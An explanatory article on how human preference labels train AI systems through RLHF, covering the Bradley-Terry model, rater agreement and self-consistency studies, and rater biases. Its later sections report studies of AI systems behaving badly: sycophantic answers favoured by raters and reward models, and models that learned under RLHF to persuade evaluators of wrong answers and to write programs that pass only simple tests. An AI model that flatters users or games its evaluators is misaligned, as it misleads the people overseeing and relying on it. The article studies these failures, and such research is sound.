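# Human rater reliability in preference data, and what changes when raters are asked to reflect

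## How does a rater's judgement become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly large language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the system towards the kind of answer that people pick. The people who judge are called raters, most of whom are paid, and each recorded choice is a preference label. The judging is the method's weak point, because raters hurry, tire, disagree with one another and share certain tastes, such as a liking for long answers, and training passes all of this on to the system.

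### One comparison, from screen to system

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the classic recipe into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Then they collect preference labels and use them to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that score highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the final training.

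For example, a user might ask how many years it takes a rent that rises 3% a year to double. Answer A is two lines long and gives the right figure, about 23 years. Answer B has headings, a friendly explanation of compounding and a worked calculation, but it wrongly divides 100 by 3 to get 33 years. A rater sees the prompt with both answers and marks a preference. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, raters used an eight-point scale, which ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other and did not allow ties. Anthropic's researchers then reduced each rating to a binary label. A rater who checked the calculation and was certain that A was better therefore produces the same label as one who hesitated and only slightly preferred A. The label also doesn't show that the preferred answer is correct, since both answers in a comparison may be wrong.

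The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. It scores A and B separately, and each update raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. After training on many thousands of such pairs, reinforcement learning begins. The system writes several answers to a new prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters don't need to see these answers. The click on the rent question affects the system only through the reward model's scores, including those on prompts unrelated to rent. If answers like B win often enough, the reward model learns to score answers higher for headings and length on all prompts.

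### Where people still do the judging

By 2026 much of this work no longer needs a rater. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the answer, and developers use the result as the reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, describes a set of 2,847 competition programming problems rewarded this way. The training software compiles the model's code, runs it against tests, and gives 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls training on checkable or rubric-graded tasks "now a standard stage of post-training", the phase that follows training on bulk text.

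A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), contrasts the difficulties of training with a checker and with raters. A checker's verdicts have little noise, but correct answers may be rare, so it is hard to find any to reward. With raters, it is hard to estimate a hidden quality from the noisy labels of people who differ. The survey treats the two methods as complements because a checker usually captures a narrow notion of quality. For example, a program could verify the figure of 23 years, but not whether the explanation would help a worried tenant.

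AI judges now do much of the grading that no program can do, partly because they cost less. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label at under a cent. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model and had the model under training grade answers itself, guided by rubrics. It reports superior performance with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", though this is a developer's claim about its own model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a rubric is still a stand-in for quality, and that strong judges following one sometimes favour answers that equally strong judges without it rate as worse.

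Many of the AI judges, though, are themselves trained on human comparisons. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics, and rewards it when the rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used two collections of human preferences and some synthetic safety data to train a generative reward model, which writes an assessment before it scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the same data in its RLHF stage. The newer Nemotron 3.5 Super learned its chat behaviour partly from a specialist "alignment teacher", which NVIDIA trained mainly by RLHF, using data that included newly collected preferences.

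Anthropic writes in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for tasks including "preference selection". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and adds that user feedback, such as a thumbs-up, may also enter training. As Lambert notes, it is unknown how much of the preference data in the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

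His rule of thumb for choosing between them is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Human bias may be low compared with an AI judge's, but he warns in his own chapter on preference data of biases towards long answers, flattery, and answers that open well. A small model of choice shows exactly how the damage from noise differs from the damage from bias.

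### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are numbers representing the quality of the two answers. Only their difference matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, large positive numbers into probabilities near 100%, and large negative numbers into probabilities near 0%. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how closely labels follow differences in quality. At β = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and when β is very large the rater almost always picks the better one, even if it is only slightly better.

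When developers fit the reward model they usually leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. They choose the model's weights to minimise −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the pairs. Leaving β out costs nothing in the fit, because labels only ever reveal the product of β and the gap. Careful raters with two similar answers and careless raters with two very different ones can produce identical data. But it does mean that the raters' carefulness ends up inside the scores. If a share q of raters picks A, the best-fitting gap for that pair is ln(q/(1 − q)), which comes to 2 when 88% pick A and to 1 when 73% do. (Some methods give each label its own β.)

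Under the same formula, a label moves the scores in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the current lead of the chosen answer. If the reward model already puts A 3 points ahead of B, one more label for A has a weight of 0.05, while a label for B has a weight of 0.95 in the opposite direction, about twenty times as much. A careless click therefore distorts the scores most on easy pairs, where the better answer already has a large lead.

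### Noise, bias and what agreement can show

Suppose A, the correct answer about the rent, is better than B by 1 point. A rater picks A with probability σ(2), or 88%, when β = 2, and σ(1), or 73%, when β = 1. Two raters who judge independently agree when both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the time when β = 2 and 61% of the time when β = 1.

This scatter is noise, and averaging across raters removes it. The majority label from three raters is right 96% of the time at β = 2 and 82% at β = 1. With enough raters, the majority label is almost always right, even in the careless group.

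Now suppose every rater likes B's headings and friendly tone enough to add 2 points to its score. B is still the worse answer, but it seems 1 point better to the raters. At β = 2, the chance that a rater picks A falls to σ(−2), or 12%. Two raters still agree 0.12² + 0.88² = 79% of the time, the same as before. This shared lean is called bias, and averaging makes it worse, with the majority of three raters now right only 4% of the time. A reward model fitted to these labels scores B higher than A by 2.

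Agreement between raters cannot establish validity, which is whether the label measures what it is meant to measure. An agreement rate of 79% is consistent with either 88% or 12% of the labels being correct, and more agreement data cannot settle which. That requires a standard from outside the raters' own labels, such as a known correct answer. Self-consistency, meaning how often the same rater gives the same label on a second occasion, has the same limit, because a rater who favours responses with headings will still favour them next week.

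The example also depends on one answer actually being better. Two raters comparing letters of condolence may want different things, and a model that gives each letter a single quality score for all raters treats that difference as noise.

Agreement still has its uses, and there are several ways to report it. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters on a two-way choice, where coin-tossers would match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

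κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance. With raw agreement of 73% and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.23/0.50 = 0.46, a little under half of the possible improvement on guessing. The chance term depends on the raters' habits. If both pick the left-hand answer 80% of the time, chance alone gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and the same 73% is worth a kappa of only 0.16. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters per item. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing labels and with graded scales, where a near miss should count for less than a flat contradiction. None of these corrections touches a shared bias. In the rent example kappa is 0.58 with the raters' taste for headings and 0.58 without it.

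### Fast judgements, slow judgements and the reflection step

Psychologists often divide thinking into two types. Type 1 is fast, automatic and nearly effortless. Type 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring because it draws on working memory. A rater uses Type 1 thinking to form the impression, within seconds, that B looks thorough. To find B's mistake, the rater needs Type 2 thinking to notice that 3% of a growing rent also grows, and then to redo the calculation. Slow thinking doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, however, because people also use it to find reasons for what they already felt.

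A reflection step is any part of a rating task that makes the rater think further before their label is recorded, such as an enforced wait, a checklist, or a look at another rater's argument. A deliberation prompt is a reflection step in the form of an instruction or question, such as a request for reasons. The rater's immediate label is the first judgement, and their label after the reflection step is the considered judgement.

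In Bradley-Terry terms, a reflection step could raise β, so that labels follow the rater's perception more closely, and it could reduce the bias in that perception. It could also change the rater's mind about what makes an answer good, which changes the r values themselves. With the true gap held at 1 point, changing β and the bias has the following effects.

| β | Shared bias towards the worse answer | Labels that pick the better answer | Agreement of two raters |
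|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | none | 88% | 79% |
| 1 | 2 points | 27% | 61% |
| 2 | 2 points | 12% | 79% |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 73% | 61% |

Suppose raters start at β = 1 with the 2-point bias, and an enforced pause doubles β without changing the bias. Agreement rises from 61% to 79%, but the share of correct labels falls from 27% to 12%. Now suppose raters at β = 2 have to check the sum, which cuts the bias from 2 points to half a point. The share of correct labels rises from 12% to 73%, but agreement falls from 79% to 61%. An experiment that measured only agreement would wrongly conclude that the pause helped and the check did harm.

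## How often do raters agree with one another and with themselves?

Two raters who compare the same two answers usually pick the same one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they were guessing. Far fewer researchers have tested whether a rater makes the same choice when given the same pair twice. In those tests, raters mostly repeated their choice when one answer was clearly better and often changed it when the two were close.

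### Agreement between raters

In an early experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), paid raters picked the best of four texts. They chose the same one as the researchers 44% of the time when the text had to carry a certain sentiment, and 38% when it had to summarise a Reddit post. Guessing would give 25%, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, and even two of the researchers matched each other only about 60% of the time.

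For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers tried to reduce disagreement between the raters and themselves. The researchers judged many summaries before writing the instructions, gave new raters immediate feedback on practice comparisons, and answered questions in a shared chat room. They kept only raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied this approach to a much wider range of requests, with about 40 contractors. One group passed a screening test and produced the training data. A second group, from the same vendors, did not take the test and served as a check.

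Raw agreement rates on two-way and four-way choices are not comparable, so the last column below corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, assuming that all options are equally likely to be chosen.

| Year | Who is compared | Raw agreement | Guessing | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Researcher and rater, four summaries | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| 2019 | Two researchers, four options | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
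| 2020 | Researcher and rater, two summaries | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| 2020 | Two researchers, two summaries | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 2020 | Two raters, two summaries | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| 2022 | Two screened raters, mixed requests | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 2022 | Two unscreened raters, mixed requests | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |

Between 2019 and 2020 the researchers' agreement with one another hardly changed. The raters' agreement with the researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, partly because raters who disagreed were dismissed. The training brought raters closer to one team's standard, but there is no sign that the team itself had a more settled idea of a good summary. In the 2022 figures, the unscreened group agreed more than the screened one, so careful selection can't be assumed to raise agreement. The paper doesn't explain this difference.

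More recent recruitment has been stricter, with similar results. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers gave 50 people with university degrees and near-perfect approval records a qualifying test of ten pairs in which one answer was clearly better. They hired 16 who got at least nine right, and collected four labels on every pair. Agreement, measured by comparing each rater with the others, ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. The qualifying test showed that these raters could recognise a clearly better answer, but many of the real pairs didn't contain one.

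An agreement rate depends on the pairs being compared as much as on the raters. In the 2020 summarisation project, rates ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the closest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest ones. The researchers' own rates ranged from 65% to 80%, and reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. A developer can raise the agreement rate by pairing good answers with bad ones.

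The same project offers rare evidence of how much of the disagreement is noise. Individual raters matched a researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters did so 77% of the time. If everyone, researchers included, independently picked the group's usual choice 83% of the time, two people would match 72% of the time and a majority of three would match a researcher 78% of the time, close to what the team found. If everyone instead agreed on 44% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, two people would still match 72% of the time, but majority voting would not raise that rate. The observed gain from voting therefore suggests that much of the disagreement was random variation around a shared preference, though that preference could itself be a bias. The team still collected only one label for most comparisons so that it could cover more of them.

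### The same rater, twice

If raters disagree because their tastes differ, each rater should still make the same choices when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared two chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer drew on stored facts about them and the other did not. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better".

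With 75 comparisons, the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, and it is wider because only ten people made the comparisons. The difference between strong and slight preferences is 15 points, with a margin of about 22, so it could be due to chance. Moving to the scale's middle option, "about the same", also counts as failing to repeat a preference, so in some of the 32%, raters may have become indifferent rather than reversed their choice. The researchers still judged the slight preferences too unreliable for testing their reward model and used only the strong ones.

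*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger repeat test, of moral choices rather than AI outputs. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and drinking habits. Each session contained 60 comparisons. The same six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the features in a new order and the patients' left and right positions shuffled. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions with valid answers.

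For each repeated scenario, the researchers counted how often each participant departed from their own more common answer. On average, participants did so 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. The rate was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and higher when different features favoured different patients.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 68% for chatbot answers because the two statistics measure different things. Someone who gives their less common answer 20% of the time will give the same answer on two random occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Someone who gives it 6% of the time will do so 89% of the time. So people were about as consistent on the hard kidney choices as on the chatbot answers, and much more consistent on the easy ones.

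Keswani and colleagues then asked whether participants had changed their moral views or merely wavered. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, with a weight for every patient feature, and checked how often the models from two sessions predicted the same choices. The match weakened slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Splitting participants at the median on both measures, steadiness of answers and steadiness of fitted models, produced four groups:

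- 147 people were steady in both respects, and relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.
- 49 gave steady answers while their models shifted, and they also moved towards fewer features.
- 55 gave unsteady answers while their models stayed much the same and continued to use many features.
- 153 were unsteady in both respects, and the weights in their models moved the most.

People in the last group may have been revising their values, or they may have had fixed views and answered inattentively. The researchers estimated each model from only 60 answers, so erratic answers alone will make the estimated weights fluctuate. The growth of the shift over time in this group (r = 0.74) can't show which explanation is right, because the measure adds up all changes since the first session and so can only rise.

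The move towards fewer features is just as ambiguous. A participant might have worked out which features matter, or might have grown tired and stopped reading the rest. A developer should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but both can produce the same choices. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell the two apart. Models trained to predict participants' choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the group unsteady in both respects than for the steadiest group.

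Time spent on a choice doesn't clearly indicate consistency either. Participants who took longer were slightly less consistent, even after the researchers controlled for scenario difficulty. But participants whose answers and models were both unstable answered faster than those with unstable answers and stable models.

### Are some labels not preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not record a preference. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions even when they have no opinion, and call these answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes in two public datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot replies during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people score requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

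The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same rater had scored. The similarity cutoff was 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where no rater saw the same prompt twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

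Both rates include differences that a good rater should produce. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. Where the replies differed, the rater may have liked one better than the other. Requiring that the same chatbot wrote both replies left 44 pairs. The paper does not give the number of consistent pairs that would pass the same filters, so the rate of inconsistency on true repeats is unknown. A robustness check applied the same similarity cutoff to a much wider pool of 43,933 pairs and found 54.9% inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs count as the same.

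The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, so raters should have scored the two differently. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, raters' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to one wording of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. On the four unequal pairs, raters scored the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of cases. Together, these clear failures make up 11.6% of the 673 cases, about a third of the headline rate. Even that figure depends on a single researcher's judgement of which prompts meant the same.

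Ghafouri and colleagues then sorted the 44 strictly identical PRISM cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no preference | 25 | The same exchange of greetings scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
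| Measurement artefact: the rater misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Keep for training |

Distinguishing the types is useful because they need different treatment. A reflection step might help a rater settle an unsettled view, but it can't uncover an opinion about a greeting if the rater never had one. The counts of each type are less trustworthy. The researchers judged each case partly by its content, so their finding that every inconsistent score on generic content was a non-attitude largely restates their own rule. They also looked only at inconsistent cases, so the counts don't show how common each type is among all labels. They acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a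 very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data.

Their most consequential claim is that inconsistent raters lean in one direction. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of an equally large random set of that rater's scores

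Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. Ghafouri and colleagues treated a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Raters' ratios correlated at −0.65 with their average harm scores, and the more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers concluded that less consistent raters tend to be more permissive, so inconsistency biases the labels as well as scattering them.

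A ceiling effect could produce this result if it compresses scores within a theme more than scores overall. Scoring everything near the top of the scale isn't enough. A rater who scores everything between 95 and 100 has little spread within any theme, but equally little overall, so the ratio comes out near 1. Suppose instead that two raters see the same harm in ten prompts: 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 in five prompts on one theme, and 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 in five others. The first rater reports those numbers and gets a ratio of 0.20 for the theme. The second is sterner and adds 40 to every score, but the scale stops at 100, so all five theme scores become 100 and the ratio falls to 0. The sterner rater averages 80 against the first rater's 50 and is perfectly consistent by this measure, although both see the same differences between prompts.

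How much of the −0.65 correlation arises this way depends on how many themes lie near the top of the scale. Nine of the 14 prompts in the seven pairs above had average scores over 50, which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. Recalculating the correlation from mid-scale themes alone would test it directly, but the paper doesn't report that calculation.

The example also shows a problem with the ratio. Prompts on one theme differ in how harmful they are, so a rater who notices the differences gets a higher ratio than one who gives every self-harm prompt a 90. Some of what the researchers call inconsistency may therefore be raters responding to real differences in harm.

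Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing high-inconsistency raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix describes a simulation that draws five raters for each prompt and labels the prompt harmful if most of them score it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% could be the 17 prompts out of about 91, or all 28 changes out of about 150. If it is the latter, removing inconsistent raters flips only about 11% of labels.

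Any change of panel will also reverse some close decisions, and the researchers did not run the simulation with a random half of the raters to see how many. Filtering by this ratio makes the panel sterner, because the consistent raters are also the stern ones. Nobody has shown that filtering makes the labels more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

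### Error, unclear criteria and differences of value

Raters can disagree because of error, unclear criteria or real differences of value. A rater who misreads an answer or clicks carelessly departs from their own standard. When the criteria are unclear, raters apply their standards faithfully but answer different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Differences of value remain even when raters have read carefully and understood the question in the same way. Repeating items exposes error, and rewording the question should remove disagreement caused by unclear criteria, but differences of value persist through both.

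In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts escape all three, using ratings from three certified psychiatrists. Four language models wrote 360 answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and comparing practice ratings. Each then worked alone, scoring every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it.

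The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers and not from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.40 as poor. When the three psychiatrists' scores were averaged, the range rose to 0.223 to 0.556. Agreement was lowest on "boundaries", or how clearly an answer set out the limits of an AI, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203, which is less agreement than chance would produce. Three other factors also had negative alphas, but these were too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

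When rating boundaries, one psychiatrist (Rater C) gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Rater A's scores averaged 3.8. In an interview, C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not pose as therapy.

Jafari and colleagues call this an irreducible conflict of values, but part of it looks more like an unclear criterion. If all three had been asked only whether the answer contained an explicit reminder, they would probably have agreed. They would then have argued about whether a good answer needs one, which is a question of value, and the interviews suggest that they would have kept disagreeing. A's first concern was whether an answer could hurt someone, B worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat, and C wanted answers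 to take account of the user's culture. The task also left each of them to fill in missing details. B pointed out that a rater has to imagine who will receive the answer, and that colleagues may imagine someone else.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for each, and least about answers on ADHD, at 0.46. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was greatest where safety matters most, but the gap is only about 0.14 points. They also describe rater C as consistently strict, citing C's high scores for severity of harm as evidence that C saw the most danger. But according to their description of the method, 5 is the best score on every factor, which would mean that C saw the least danger.

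More discussion beforehand might have raised agreement, but Jafari and colleagues doubt this would have been an improvement, since experts who talk for long enough may simply conform. The same doubt applies to the 95% agreement that the summarisation researchers reached after discussing their comparisons.

Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we can't tell how much of their disagreement was error. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating project would add only $250 to the cost. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, about twice as many as each of the ten returning participants judged in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Repeats would not identify a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring", because that rater would be consistent. Finding such a rater takes other methods, such as interviews about how raters read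 the criteria or statistical comparisons between groups of raters.

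## What besides quality moves a rater's judgement?

Raters tend to prefer long answers, confident wording and agreement with the user, though most of these biases have a small effect on any single comparison. Convincing arguments for false conclusions are a more serious problem, and training on human approval can make a system better at producing them.

### Length and position

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type a prompt, read answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, used a sample of these votes to estimate how much features such as length affect an answer's rating. They fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which an answer's rating is the overall rating of the AI model that wrote it plus a bonus or penalty for each feature. They repeated the analysis on comparisons that AI judges made for another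 test, WildBench. The table gives the average effect in rating points.

| Feature of the answer | Human voters | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | +40.8 (±2.3) | +48.5 (±1.4) |
| Position in the pair | 2.7 (±2.4) | 37.5 (±1.1) |
| Easier reading | +10.8 (±1.8) | −3.9 (±1.0) |
| More formal tone | −15.2 (±1.4) | −4.3 (±0.8) |

Human voters gave the longer answer an advantage of about 41 points, at a time when only 50 points separated the best model on the site from the tenth best. This advantage has a modest effect on a single comparison, raising the longer answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 53% by the paper's formula, or to 56% by the usual chess formula. With β = 1, that is a shift of 0.1 to 0.24 points in Bradley-Terry terms, compared with the 2 points that headings and a friendly tone added in the rent example. A bias this small rarely overturns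 a clear difference in quality, but it affects close pairs, always in favour of the longer answer.

Dekoninck and colleagues call the whole effect a bias, but their data can't show that all of it is. Their statistical model accounts for each AI model's overall quality, but not for the quality of each answer. If a model's longer answers are also more complete, some of the 41 points come from raters preferring substance. To isolate a preference for length, researchers would have to pad answers without adding anything useful.

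An answer's position had almost no effect on human raters. Developers can also easily turn any position bias into noise by shuffling the two answers at random, but this doesn't address length bias, because an answer's length is the same wherever it appears.

The AI judges had a much stronger position bias than people did, and they slightly preferred text that was harder to read, while people preferred text that was easier to read. The two groups judged different prompts and answers, so the gap between the columns isn't due only to differences between people and machines. It is still too large to justify using one group's figures to correct the other's labels.

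### Confident wording

Confident claims are easier to believe. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether this affects people who check AI answers for errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. One group of crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, a second scored its overall quality, and a third scored how assertive it sounded. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

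Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complicated language had no such effect on how many errors the workers reported, although the complicated answers also contained fewer than ordinary ones.

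The researchers did their own checks knowing what they expected to find, and they concede that these checks are not strictly unbiased. Repeating them with independent fact-checkers would give firmer evidence. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but this is weak evidence of bias because good answers may sound more confident.

Raters may overlook errors partly because finding them takes effort. In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues compared the errors that one group of crowd workers marked with the quality scores that another group gave. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Refusals are easier to spot, because spotting a factual error requires checking the fact. The workers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors.

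The same experiment included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though the instructions told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which a poor first impression spreads to every other judgement. A simpler possible explanation for the low factuality ratings is that workers who see a news article next to a summary of a different article may call the summary false because the article is the only evidence they have.

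### Agreement with the user

An AI system that tells users what they want to hear is called sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human preference labels reward this. They took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic had used to train assistants to be helpful, and asked GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the others stayed the same.

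No feature changed the chance that a rater preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, which is similar to the effect of length in Chatbot Arena. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of the labels set aside for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset.

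The analysis is weakened by its reliance on GPT-4 to decide which answers were truthful. If a user was right but GPT-4 did not label the agreeing answer as truthful, a rater could have chosen that answer for its accuracy, and the analysis would wrongly attribute the choice to agreement. The result suggests that raters have some preference for agreement, but the strength of that preference is uncertain.

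Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowd workers without internet access judged each pair of answers, one explaining the mistake and the other convincingly agreeing with the user. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

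The workers were not the users who held these beliefs, so the agreeable answers weren't flattering them. They more likely made mistakes because they failed to recognise a false argument than because they enjoyed being agreed with. The agreeable answers were also unusually strong, since the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and used a reward model to pick the best. The experiment therefore shows what a persuasive system might achieve, not how often ordinary answers mislead people.

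In a separate test, the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it still scored the agreeable answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. These figures come from one reward model trained on both human and AI judgements, so they don't measure how often people prefer agreeable answers.

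### Wrong answers that persuade

If raters approve a convincing wrong answer, training will favour whatever made it convincing, even if nobody asked for persuasive falsehoods. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after such training.

In the reading task, a small language model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing website, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. Each had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Both tasks had known correct answers, and the researchers paid more for correct verdicts.

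They trained the reading model in two ways, one using a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments, and the other using a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Their pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

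| Task and source of reward | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but the answers were hardly more correct. In the first row, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two options, which is worse than random guessing. Errors there rose by much more than approvals did, so people also rejected more of the right answers.

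The evaluators tried as hard after the model was trained as before. Those judging reading answers used the full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every version of the experiment, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

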